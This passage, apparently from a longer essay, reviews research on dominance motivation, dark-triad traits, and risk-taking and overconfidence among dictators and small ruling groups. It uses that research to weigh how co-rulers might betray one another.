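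The size of these effects is harder to judge, because Maner and Case mostly report which leaders behaved badly and under what conditions, and say little about by how much. Size matters here because showing when a trait has an effect takes far more data than showing that it has one. Suppose that dominance motivation correlates at 0.3 with sabotage when power is unstable and at 0 when it is stable. Researchers would need about 85 leaders to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation at the usual 5% threshold. They would need about 334 leaders, half in each condition, to have the same chance of showing that the two correlations differ. In smaller studies, a clear link in one condition and none in the other can easily be due to chance.

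The pattern recurred across many tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Maner was an author of all these papers, and they came out before most psychologists registered their analysis plans in advance, as Anderson and colleagues did for the workplace study. A large preregistered replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be more informative than another variation from the same group.

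It is also unclear which trait caused the sabotage. *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which dominance correlates with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so some of what looks like a desire for dominance could be callousness.

The most serious limitation in applying these experiments to a tiny ruling group is that each leader stood alone above several subordinates, with no equally powerful colleagues who could retaliate. The leaders also had little to lose except a role in a short experiment. A ruler who loses his position may lose his life, which could make even a man with little desire to command others suspicious of an able colleague. Character might therefore matter less among rulers than it did among the students.

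### Secure and insecure positions

Leaders who could not lose their position did not sabotage anyone, even when their dominance motivation was high. Maner and Case take this as a correction to the saying that absolute power corrupts, since the power that corrupted leaders in their experiments was unstable.

A small calculation shows how this result could fit with the vizier model. Suppose a leader keeps an able colleague whenever

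value of the colleague's work > chance that the colleague displaces him × value he puts on his position

Dominance motivation raises the last term. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a moderate leader values his position at 100 and a dominance-motivated leader values it at 400.

| Situation | Value of the colleague's work | Chance of displacement | Moderate leader's expected loss | Dominance-motivated leader's expected loss |
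|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable power | 10 | 5% | 5, so he keeps the colleague | 20, so he removes the colleague |
| Stable power | 10 | 0% | 0, so he keeps the colleague | 0, so he keeps the colleague |
| Unstable power and a rival group | 30 | 5% | 5, so he keeps the colleague | 20, so he keeps the colleague |
| Unstable power and little need for the colleague | 2 | 5% | 5, so he removes the colleague | 20, so he removes the colleague |

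The first three rows reproduce the pattern in the experiments. The fourth row is closer to a group that needs nobody's help, and there the moderate leader behaves as badly as the other leader. Character makes the most difference when colleagues are dangerous but still useful. The calculation leaves out the difficulty and risk of removing someone, which may be high if the colleague has his own troops.

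Power is rarely stable outside a laboratory. The students could trust the researchers to keep their word, but nobody can make a dictator keep such a promise. AI that obeyed only one person might make that person secure, but it would leave his partners more vulnerable. Similarly, if one member of a triumvirate controls all the guards, the other two hold highly unstable power.

Dominance-motivated students shared information freely in the equal-rank condition, where nobody could rise above anyone else. Maner and Case describe later studies in which the group had no leader yet and any member might become one. In those studies, dominance-motivated participants favoured an unstable hierarchy, although they had heard that a stable one would be better for the group. They also disrupted communication among the others and spread negative gossip about them. A junta that has not settled who is in charge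 looks more like this open contest than like the fixed equality of the earlier experiments.

According to the Rotterdam School of Management, employees high in trait dominance who thought their boss favoured them over their colleagues were especially prone to undermine those colleagues. A ruler who tries to calm an ambitious deputy with special treatment could therefore make things worse for everyone else in the group.

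Insecurity also made some leaders more cautious. In a 2007 experiment that Maner and Case describe, participants could bet some or all of the $5 they had earned on their performance in a task, tripling their stake if they did well. People with low dominance and prestige motivation bet more when the researchers put them in charge, while people with high scores on both bet less. In a second experiment, leaders with high scores became especially careful when they could lose their rank, but not when it was secure. The same person might therefore take risks to win power but avoid them when afraid of losing it. However, small bets and a virtual balloon game are poor stand-ins for a coup, and neither experiment covered the stage before a person has any power.

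### Rival groups and wars

Dominance-motivated leaders also stopped sabotaging the talented member when they heard that their group was competing against another. They gave that person a useful role and room to work. In Maner and Mead's experiments, the leaders came to see the talented member as less of a threat. Maner and Case think competition between groups shifts leaders' view of the situation from "me against you" to "us against them". The calculation above would predict the same behaviour for a simpler reason, that talent is worth more in a contest.

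A tiny group that ruled the whole world would lack the foreign rivals that the rulers of a single country normally have. The experiments suggest that lacking an enemy leads to bad behavior mainly when rulers' hold on power is also insecure, because leaders with stable power behaved well without one. The worst case would be three rulers who have no outside enemy but can still overthrow each other.

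An outside enemy does not always protect a ruler's colleagues from him. Stalin had much of the Red Army's high command shot in 1937 and 1938, while Germany was rearming. In the laboratory experiments, rival groups could not recruit the talented member, whereas the enemy in Egorov and Sonin's model tries to recruit the vizier. An enemy that can offer a colleague a deal makes that colleague both more useful and more dangerous to the ruler, so the threat could lead the ruler either to keep him or to remove him.

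*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) reviews evidence that followers also become more willing to accept dominant leaders when their group is in conflict with another or the economy is uncertain. Rulers can therefore gain from inventing an enemy. But an invented enemy is unlikely to make a ruler treat his colleagues better, because he knows he does not really need their help against it.

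Leaders who want power may be more likely to get into wars. In *Power, Affiliation, and War* (1993), the psychologist David Winter scored historical speeches and official messages for imagery about power and about friendly relations, and found that a lot of power imagery combined with little about friendship tended to go with war. Winter's power motive is a broad wish to have an impact on other people, which overlaps with dominance motivation but isn't the same. The speeches are also weak evidence about any one person's character. Some were the British monarch's addresses to Parliament, which ministers have long written, and a government that expects a war will probably talk about strength whoever leads it. If the link is real, some of the leaders most likely to suppress their colleagues in peacetime would also be the most likely to get into wars.

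### When others band together

Ronay and colleagues tested when people resist a dominant leader in three studies with 1,246 participants in total. In the first, 352 students in 58 groups played the executive committee of an advertising firm, whose head needed a majority to approve a merger. Members had goals such as a promotion or better work, and could reach them only by forming coalitions. Across the three studies, people banded together against dominant leaders, sometimes aiming to replace them. Low trust in the leader and gossip about him helped explain the opposition.

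The first person to call openly for a leader's removal takes a large risk if nobody follows. Gossiping about the leader in private is a less risky way to find out whether others agree. Ronay and colleagues also cite an analysis of 48 small-scale societies by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm and others, which found evidence of collective attempts to remove an overly dominant leader in 80% of cases. Members of these societies know one another well and can walk away from a bully, but a dictator's colleagues usually can't walk away.

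Dominant leaders may underestimate the opposition they provoke. Columbia Business School's *Why Some Bosses Are Bullies* describes research in which managers who acted dominantly tended to underestimate how badly their employees took it. In one study, participants who had first thought about the harm to their relationships chose to act dominantly a third as often as those who had thought about the benefits. At least some domineering behaviour therefore seems to come from a misjudgement that a person can correct, though a ruler whose colleagues are afraid to complain may never discover his mistake.

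Dominant leaders sometimes keep their position despite opposition. "Two Ways to Stay at the Top", a 2022 article in Maner's *Publications*, describes both dominance and prestige as viable ways to keep rank over time.

The size of the group affects how easily opposition can form. In a group of seven, the six people below the leader form 15 pairs who could talk without his knowledge. In a group of three, there is one pair. A dominance-motivated leader then has only one friendship to prevent, and a discontented colleague has only one person to sound out. If that person reports him, he has nobody else to turn to. But if the two come to trust each other, they outnumber the leader, and two people can keep a plot secret more easily than six.

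## Dark-triad traits among political rulers

Members of a very small ruling group need to know whether their colleagues will keep their word. Dominance motivation is a poor guide, because someone can love giving orders and still be honest. Psychologists measure untrustworthiness more directly with scales for the dark triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Recent work often adds sadism to form a dark tetrad.

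### Four traits and a common core

*A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) describes Machiavellianism as self-interested manipulation, duplicity and a cynical disregard for morality. Narcissists have a heightened sense of their own importance, feel entitled to special treatment and need a great deal of admiration. Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy with manipulativeness, superficial charm, fearlessness and antisocial impulsiveness. Sadists take pleasure in other people's suffering.

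All four traits are matters of degree. Althaus and Baumann point out that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but very few would kill former friends to consolidate their power. Clinicians diagnose some extreme cases as personality disorders, using fairly arbitrary cut-offs.

A standard clinical checklist divides psychopathy into a cold part (cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt) and an impulsive part (poor self-control, quick anger and no realistic goals). Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are cold but self-controlled. According to *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on how common such people are, it is somewhat reassuring that coldness and impulsiveness tend to go together, since impulsive people are usually bad at gaining and keeping power.

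People who score high on one dark trait also tend to score high on the others. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues therefore proposed a common core, which they call the Dark Factor, or D. Psychologists infer general intelligence in the same way, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. D is a tendency to pursue one's own interests even when this harms other people, while holding beliefs that justify it. For example, a ruler who has his partner arrested may sincerely think that the partner was about to do the same to him, or that the country needed the arrest.

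*What is malevolence?* notes that D doesn't fully capture any single dark trait. In a ruling group, a person's level of D may be a fair guide to whether he would betray his colleagues, but his particular mix of traits probably matters more for when he would do it and what might stop him.

### How each trait might break a pact

Imagine that three generals have seized power together and agreed that each will command a third of the army.

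*What is malevolence?* links Machiavellianism to long-term planning. A Machiavellian general would therefore keep an agreement with his partners for years if it benefited him, then break it when one was ill and the other abroad. His good behaviour until then would be weak evidence of his intentions. But his partners can control him by keeping their own regiments and staying alert, so that he has little to gain from betraying them.

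Smith and colleagues describe a study of 231 local politicians in the United Kingdom. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism reported more political manoeuvring, but among the 178 whose performance other people rated, higher scorers did not get significantly worse ratings. Councillors have little to gain from a major betrayal, so these findings may not apply to rulers who have more to gain from one.

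An impulsive psychopath cannot wait, and threats of later punishment have less effect on him. He might seize a partner's barracks after an argument, with no plan for the next day. His colleagues would probably notice the problem early, perhaps before the coup, and leave him out. Fearlessness, another side of psychopathy, is useful in a plotter because it keeps him calm under pressure. Smith and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Scott Lilienfeld and others that used experts' ratings of 42 American presidents. Presidents with more fearless dominance were rated higher on persuading the public, handling crises and overall performance. Impulsive antisocial tendencies had almost none of these benefits and were associated with attempts at impeachment.

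A narcissist thinks he deserves to be above the others, so a pact among equals insults him, however much wealth and power it gives him. He may break an agreement that a calmer man in his position would keep. His partners could try to satisfy him with titles and parades, which are cheaper than giving him regiments, but he might take these as proof that he should be in charge. *What is malevolence?* adds that narcissists often make a good first impression but lose favour when people get to know them. Members of a ruling group see each other for years, so a narcissist's charm would have time to wear off.

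American presidents whom experts rated as more narcissistic were also more likely to start disputes with other countries unilaterally, according to research that Smith and colleagues summarise. This fits with a reluctance to share decisions, although a president who acts without allies is in a different position from a general who must divide control of a country with two others.

A sadistic general could find victims among prisoners and leave his well-armed partners alone. Spitefulness, a related trait, would be more of a threat to them because it is a willingness to harm oneself in order to hurt someone else. Deterrence depends on people wanting to avoid losses, and a spiteful man will accept a loss if his enemy suffers more. *What is malevolence?* reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in which 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. The question was hypothetical,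 but the answers suggest that the wish is not rare.

These claims are deduced from the definitions of the traits, and experiments with economic games are a better test. The traits also overlap, so a real general is unlikely to be a pure case of any of them. For example, a narcissist with strong Machiavellian tendencies might resent his partners from the first day but hide it for ten years.

### Fourteen strongmen and 143 other politicians

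*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared 157 leaders who stood in 81 elections worldwide between June 2016 and July 2019. It classed 14 of them as autocrats, based on how journalists and other observers usually described them. The 14 include Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Narendra Modi, Benjamin Netanyahu, Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump.

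After each election, the researchers emailed scholars who studied that country's politics and asked them to rate the candidates. About one in five answered, for a total of more than 1,800 raters and an average of about six per candidate. For each trait, the scholars judged two short statements about the candidate, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive". Scores ran from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

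The usual measure of such a difference is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Nai and Toros calculated d with a shortcut that assumes the groups are the same size. Their groups had 14 and 143 members, and correcting for this makes the differences considerably larger.

| Trait | 14 autocrats | 143 others | Published d | Corrected d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
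| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 1.17 | 1.79 | 0.51 (lower) | 0.88 (lower) |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 0.48 (lower) | 0.83 (lower) |
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 2.37 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.44 | 2.68 | 0.22 (lower) | 0.38 (lower) |
| Openness | 1.93 | 1.97 | 0.03 (lower) | 0.06 (lower) |

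The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance, though the difference in extraversion came close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average autocrat scored higher than about 88% of the other candidates on psychopathy, 84% on narcissism and 81% on Machiavellianism.

Among the 14 autocrats, Putin scored highest for emotional stability and Trump lowest. Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia, who resigned in 2018 after mass protests, was the only one who did not score low on a combined measure of friendliness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Emmanuel Macron, whom Nai and Toros did not class as an autocrat, was among the leaders who scored above 3.5 out of 4 for narcissism.

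### Doubts about the strongmen's scores

The raters knew the leaders' politics and leaned somewhat to the left on average, while the 14 autocrats were on the right. Nai and Toros therefore also compared the autocrats with 59 right-wing candidates they had not classed as autocrats. The gap fell from 0.90 points to 0.50 for psychopathy, from 0.62 to 0.40 for narcissism and from 0.65 to 0.38 for Machiavellianism. The Machiavellianism gap was no longer quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Because there were only 14 autocrats, the true gap in psychopathy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

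This comparison would remove the bias if left-leaning scholars were equally harsh on everyone on the right. It would not help if they were especially harsh on leaders they thought were a danger to democracy, which seems likely enough. Among ordinary voters, partisanship can change such ratings a great deal without always reversing them. Smith and colleagues give the example of one set of American samples in which strong Democrats gave Trump an average of 6.50 for Machiavellianism, while strong Republicans gave him 3.80. In another study they cite, Hillary Clinton's voters placed Trump in the 99th percentile on a scale of narcissistic traits, and his own voters placed him in the 94th.

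The classification of leaders as autocrats may also overlap with the personality ratings. Nai and Toros describe their autocrats as men who take a bellicose approach to politics and regularly threaten opponents. Anyone who fits this description is likely to seem callous and quarrelsome. The scholars who gave the ratings did not decide who counted as an autocrat, but they had presumably read much the same news coverage as the observers whose descriptions the classification relied on.

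The scholars may also have let one overall impression of each leader, good or bad, influence all their answers. In a statistical analysis of the eight traits, a single dimension accounted for 53% of the variation, with the dark traits at one end and agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at the other. This dimension could reflect the common core, but it could equally reflect how much the scholars disliked someone. Either way, the ratings are little help in judging whether a given leader is a patient manipulator or an impulsive bully, which is what his partners would most need to know.

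The choice of leaders also causes problems. Nai and Toros included only autocrats who had gained real national power, but the comparison group also included losing candidates. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, which Smith and colleagues cite, each additional point of psychopathy was associated with a vote share about 6% higher. Some of the gap may therefore be a difference between successful and unsuccessful politicians. But Nai and Toros also left far-right leaders such as Geert Wilders and Marine Le Pen out of the autocratic group because they had not won national power. If these leaders were in the comparison group, they probably made the gap smaller.

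Everyone in the study had stood in an election, and none of the 14 had come to power in a military coup. A candidate has to appeal to millions of strangers, which narcissists are often good at, whereas an officer who joins a junta needs the trust of a few colleagues who have known him for years. Several of the 14 had also ruled for a long time before anyone rated them, so years in office may have shaped their scores.

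The study is reasonable evidence that informed observers see elected strongmen as harsher and more self-important than other politicians, including others on the right. It is only weak evidence for the second premise of the four-step argument, which requires the winners of a ruthless contest to differ from the rivals they defeated.

### Saddam Hussein, Hitler and Kim Jong-il

The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal studied men who fit the argument better. In three papers published between 2007 and 2009, they asked academics or people with first-hand experience of a leader to rate Saddam Hussein, Adolf Hitler and Kim Jong-il on a long psychiatric questionnaire. An ordinary adult scores about 50 on this questionnaire, and the standard deviation is 10. Smith and colleagues report the averages.

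| Ruler | Sadistic traits | Narcissistic traits |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| Adolf Hitler | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Kim Jong-il | 81.1 | 76.0 |

All of these scores are more than two standard deviations above average, and two are more than three above. People who lived under a ruler may know things a foreign scholar does not, but they also have good reason to hate him. Everyone who filled in the questionnaire already knew about the killings.

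The three profiles are very similar. This may be because a certain kind of man becomes a tyrant, or because people share one picture of a tyrant and apply it to each case. Ratings of less notorious dictators would help settle this. Kim is also a poor test of which traits help people win contests for power, since he inherited his position from his father.

A broader study from 2004, also in the scoping review, used existing personality ratings of 42 historical and contemporary leaders to measure how closely each resembled a typical psychopath. The 29 respected leaders averaged −0.14 and the 13 controversial ones 0.21. But a leader who seems cruel is unlikely to be widely respected, so the two groups would differ somewhat even if the ratings reflected only reputation.

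Smith and colleagues found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians published in English since 2002. Half dealt with the United States, and nearly half reported findings about Trump. Fifteen used either the international survey behind Nai and Toros's work or a set of expert ratings of American presidents. In 32 studies, the researchers relied at least partly on the judgement of outsiders. Only seven of the 40 involved politicians directly. Most of this research is about people who compete for votes under the rule of law.

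Studies based on politicians' own answers disagree about whether politicians have darker personalities than other people. According to *What is malevolence?*, 1,632 candidates in German state elections who answered a six-item questionnaire scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. Candidates have reason to make themselves look good, so the true difference could be larger. Yet Nai and Toros mention a study in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on Honesty-Humility, which is close to the opposite of D. Danish politics may attract more honest people, or Danish politicians may be better than voters at making themselves look honest on questionnaires.

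### Whether dark traits help people rise

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people, by which they mean people with at least some very pronounced dark traits, often rise to power. Such people want power more than others do. Some of their traits may help them get it, above all when a state is unstable and the law is weak, because anyone reluctant to betray or murder is then at a disadvantage. And other people often fail to see what they are like. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill remarked on this mistake and added that he did not think he was wrong about Stalin, and Harry Truman also had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements. (Althaus and Baumann concede that statesmen may say such things only to keep an alliance together.)

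Althaus and Baumann's main historical evidence is a list of dictators who showed these traits, including Mussolini, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. The list shows that malevolent people can reach the top, but it leaves out those who ended up in prison or in minor posts, so it can't establish whether the traits helped. Their point about unstable states is more convincing, though it is a plausible argument rather than a measured effect.

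Two meta-analyses cover more ordinary settings. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and leader emergence. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 for narcissism, and found that extraversion could explain it. Narcissists seem to become leaders more often because they are outgoing, not because they are entitled.

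These results agree fairly well with the 14-year study of American workplaces, in which extraverts gained power and disagreeable people neither gained nor lost it. If the correlations held all the way up to a one-in-a-million position, the people there would on average be more psychopathic than about 64% of the population and more narcissistic than about 79%. Such a ruler would be somewhat unusual, but far less extreme than the three dictators in Coolidge and Segal's research. The correlation in violent contests would have to be about 0.4, nearly six times the observed 0.07, for rulers to average two standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy. Violent contests may select that strongly, but no study has measured it.

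Enough people have dark-triad traits to supply candidates for power, whether selection for those traits is strong or weak. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples, totalling 11,497 adults, that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%, with a wide margin of error (1.6% to 7.9%). Studies that used the strictest checklist, which gives weight to criminal behaviour, found only 1.2%. In some professional groups, including managers and executives, the figure was 12.9%. Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary even more. From the same American survey of about 43,000 adults, researchers obtained 6.2% when only one symptom had to cause distress or difficulties in a person's life, and 1.0% when all of them did.

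In the survey of 37,000 people, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell themselves. About 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. On a website where anyone can take the test, about 3% score as high on D as a person who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one. An elite of 1,000 people would include about 30 such people if it resembled the website's visitors.

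However, prevalence alone does not make a group of such people likely. If three rulers were drawn at random from the general population, where 4.5% have psychopathy, there would be a 13% chance that at least one had it and a 0.6% chance that at least two did. If they were drawn at random from the professional groups, where the rate is 12.9%, the chances would be 34% and about 5%. Two such people would rarely end up together unless the contest for power strongly favoured them or they chose each other as allies.

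*What is malevolence?* acknowledges that there is even less evidence about keeping power than about gaining it. One study of corporate managers found that those with psychopathic traits communicated well and sometimes impressed their superiors, but managed people poorly and got bad reviews from subordinates. This pattern suits someone climbing a hierarchy but may suit a member of a small ruling group less well, because he no longer has superiors to impress and depends on the goodwill or fear of people who know him well.

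### When a ruler is expected to be cruel

Most judgements about the character of dead dictators are based on what they did in office. People tend to explain conduct by character and overlook the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A ruler in a country where every predecessor shot captured plotters may do the same because his officers expect it, or because he believes mercy would get him killed. When Saddam Hussein became president in 1979, Iraq had had several successful coups in little more than twenty years, and anyone in his position would have learned that a ruler who was not vigilant could be overthrown.

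An act is evidence of a ruler's character only to the extent that rulers of a different character would not have done it, so how much it reveals depends on what is customary in his country. Suppose that 20% of rulers are callous. Where executing plotters is customary, 90% of callous rulers and 80% of the others might do it. By Bayes' rule, learning that a ruler has executed plotters then raises the probability that he is callous only from 20% to 22%. Where such executions are almost unheard of, perhaps 50% of callous rulers and 5% of the others would do it, and the same news raises the probability to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

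This weakens the case against many dictators, particularly where the victims were rivals with troops of their own, but it does less to explain cruelty that served no purpose. Althaus and Baumann write that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and had victims' relatives made to watch, and that Mao enjoyed watching people suffer. They also cite Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who said that Hitler had a film of the hanging of the 1944 plotters shown repeatedly. Speer is not a neutral witness, since he spent years after the war distancing himself from Hitler. If accounts like these are accurate, though, fear of a coup is a poor explanation, because watching a film in private would not deter other plotters.

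Rulers can also protect themselves without killing anyone, by moving officers from post to post or dividing the army into rival forces. A ruler who goes straight to executions when milder measures would have worked reveals more about his personality than one who has run out of alternatives. Historians can sometimes tell from the records whether milder measures would have worked, but a frightened ruler may have believed they would not.

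Althaus and Baumann compare Stalin with Khrushchev, who broadly shared his ideology and did far less harm. Character may explain the difference, but Khrushchev and his colleagues had also all lived in fear of arrest under Stalin, which gave them a strong common interest in ending the killing, whatever their personalities.

The objection also only partly defends a ruler's character. As Hayek argued, people with ordinary scruples tend to avoid such posts, and some rulers step down or flee rather than kill to stay. Willingness to do whatever the position demands is itself a trait, though a more common one than sadism. The distinction may matter to the ruler's colleagues mainly because it affects how they can protect themselves. If he kills only when he feels threatened, they can try to make him feel safe, but this will not work if he enjoys killing.

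## Risk-taking and overconfidence among those who seize power

A ruler who takes no pleasure in killing and feels no threat from his colleagues may still attack them if he expects to win easily. The first premise of the four-step argument is that ruthless contests favour people prone to taking risks, but people take the same risk for different reasons. Suppose a coup has a 30% chance of success. A risk-seeking officer may know this and go ahead anyway, because he wants the prize badly or enjoys the danger. An overconfident officer might refuse if he knew the odds, but go ahead because he thinks his chance is 70%.

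If a man who overestimates his chances and a gambler who knowingly accepts poor odds both succeed in seizing power, a historian will struggle to tell them apart. Their partners should care about the difference, because better information might stop the overconfident man but would not stop the gambler.

### What success teaches a gambler

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a gamble only by the people who came through it. A post on the blog of Cambridge University Press points out that coups and rebellions fail much more often than they succeed. Anyone who starts one is therefore probably willing to take risks, and anyone who wins has just had an experience that suggests he will win again. The claim about failure is truer of rebellions than of coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. (Their count leaves out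 plots that the police broke up before anyone moved.)

In a made-up example, 1,000 plotters each have to win three gambles: a coup, a showdown with a rival and a war. Fifty of them are skilled and win each gamble 75% of the time, while the other 950 win 25% of the time. On average, about 36 plotters win all three, of whom 21 are skilled and 15 are lucky. A survivor who knew these figures would put his chance of being skilled at 59% and his chance of winning a fourth gamble at 54%. But if he had initially given himself a 50% chance of being skilled, three wins would raise that to 96%, and he would put his chance of winning the fourth gamble at 73%.

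Some of the confidence of a man who has seized power is reasonable, since winning is evidence of skill. But he overrated himself to begin with, and by the time he holds power, the people who might have corrected him are dead or afraid of him.

Overconfidence also affects who attempts a coup. If several officers estimate the odds that a coup will succeed, some will guess too high and others too low, and those who guess too high are more likely to try. Plotters can therefore be overconfident on average even if officers in general are not.

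### Soldiers, rebels and revolutionaries in office

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, used rulers' careers to infer their attitude to force. They assembled the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and tested which were most likely to start wars and militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start them.

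In their 2012 draft, Horowitz and Stam explain the result for rebels by self-selection. People who choose something as dangerous as leading a rebellion are likely to remain willing to take risks in office. By contrast, Horowitz and Stam think that service without combat made soldiers familiar with force but did not teach them its consequences, which sounds more like misjudgement than a taste for danger.

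Combat veterans were no more likely than others to start disputes, except in extremely autocratic regimes and those with weak civilian control of the army. Horowitz and Stam attribute this exception partly to selection, because such regimes reward people who are unusually willing to use violence. This finding fits the first premise best, because ruthless contests for power mostly take place in regimes like these.

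Fighting may also change the people who do it. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey in which retired American officers who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk than those who had not. In Burundi, people from villages that had seen fighting took more risks and gave less weight to the future. A man who fought his way to power may therefore have become bolder and less patient through fighting, rather than gaining power because he already had those traits.

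The main difficulty with all this evidence is confounding, where something else could cause both the type of leader and the conflict. A country with dangerous neighbours may prefer military men as leaders and also get into more wars whoever leads it. Horowitz and Stam controlled for this and for how likely a leader was to have military experience. They also looked at leaders whose route into office was as close to random as they could find, and their results held.

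Colgan (2013), in *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict*, studied leaders who came to power through revolutions. Confounding is harder to remove here because a revolution brings a certain kind of person to power but also frightens the neighbours, breaks alliances and leaves borders poorly defended. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, therefore separate the effects of the revolution itself from those of the new leader's administration. Disputes that a revolutionary starts twenty years after taking power are better evidence of his character than those he starts in his first month, though even then he may be acting on ideology rather than a taste for risk. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, argues that revolutionary leaders are also more willing to commit mass killing, which fits fanaticism or callousness at least as well as boldness.

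Skill can also be mistaken for boldness. According to the British research centre CREST, the predicted number of terrorist incidents in a year more than doubles when a militant group's leader has combat experience, and the number of deaths more than triples. Groups whose leaders had formal military training were less lethal. Combat veterans may attack more because they know how to do it. Heads of state can rely on generals for this knowledge, which might be one reason why combat experience made less difference in Horowitz and Stam's data.

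Individual leaders often fit the categories badly. An article from the University of Pennsylvania about Horowitz's later work gives Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as examples of conflict-prone leaders with a military background but no combat experience. Saddam never served as a regular officer, and he was wounded in 1959 while trying to assassinate Iraq's prime minister, so he looks more like a former rebel. Jimmy Carter served in the American navy without seeing combat, but he was not notably warlike.

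The studies of heads of state support the idea that people who reach office by a dangerous route tend to take more risks in office. They do not show that bold rebels beat cautious ones, because they leave out rebels who lost and never became heads of state. A ruler's disputes with neighbouring countries are also only indirect evidence of how he would treat a coalition partner in his own capital.

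### Experiments on confidence and power

Dominic Johnson and his co-authors tested the link between confidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Players predicted how well they would do compared with everyone else, then played national leaders in a simulated conflict. They were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone was linked to high expectations across the whole sample, but not among men alone or women alone, so the link could reflect some other difference between the sexes.

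Johnson and his co-authors measured confidence rather than assigning it at random, so another trait, plausibly narcissism, may have caused both the confidence and the attacks. *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression* (2007) reports that highly narcissistic men had more than ten times the odds of attacking in a simulated war game. If 10% of other men attacked, ten times the odds would mean that about 53% of the narcissists did. Funder and Ozer recommend suspicion of effects that large, and it is especially warranted here because stress and attitudes to hierarchy affected attacks in ways the researchers had not predicted.

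Power may make people more optimistic, whatever they were like before. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies of this. People who generally felt powerful saw risks more optimistically, and so did people whom the researchers had prompted to think about having power. The prompted participants also acted in a more risk-seeking way when the risk was unprotected sex. The effect came from optimism about the dangers rather than participants' belief in their own abilities, and it was weaker when powerful people felt responsible. The participants were students, though a press release on Newswise extended the findings to heads of state.

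In one of the five studies, which used a face-to-face negotiation, people with a greater sense of power took the risk of telling the other side what they wanted. This exposes a person to exploitation but makes a good bargain easier to find. Such risk-taking may help a ruling group, since trusting a partner is a risk too, and a ruler who is too timid to take it may be as difficult to work with as a reckless one.

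*Power and overconfident decision making* describes five more experiments, including one that assigned people to powerful or powerless roles. Power led to overconfident decisions that cost the powerful money. In one experiment, the link disappeared when people were not thinking about their power. Rulers are unlikely to forget theirs, because bodyguards and other signs of their position remind them of it.

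Taking more risks is sometimes the better choice. The University of Calgary (2016) gives the example of a company that has a 95% chance of winning its full claim at trial and can settle for 90% of it. Going to trial is riskier but worth more on average. Power made people take more risks when they expected to discuss their decision with others, so some of a ruler's boldness may be meant for his colleagues to see.

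A closely related finding has failed to replicate. A 2010 study with 42 participants reported that expansive "power poses" made people feel more powerful and take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 participants. Those who held the poses said they felt more powerful but did not take more risks. Anderson and Galinsky used different methods, so this does not refute their findings, but it suggests that a brief feeling of power may not be enough to change behaviour.

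Studies conflict on whether people take more risks when their power is insecure. *Something to lose and nothing to gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) reports four studies in which people with unstable power took more risks than people with stable power. Among powerless people, those who could not rise took more risks than those who might. Jordan and colleagues attribute both effects to stress. Yet in Maner's 2007 experiments, leaders who strongly wanted power became especially careful when they could lose it. Perhaps most people take more risks under that stress, while those who care most about their position become cautious to protect it. Or one of the results may be a fluke. A single large study that measured motives while varying the stability of power would be a good way to find out.

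Partners who have fallen out may take more risks for two reasons. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports that rivalry increases risk-taking, so a co-ruler might take chances against an old competitor that he would not take against a stranger. *Rank, Stress, and Risk* (2024) conjectures that people who lose rank take risks to regain it. If so, demoting a colleague without removing him could be more dangerous than either removing him or leaving his rank intact.

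### Two rulers who both expect to win

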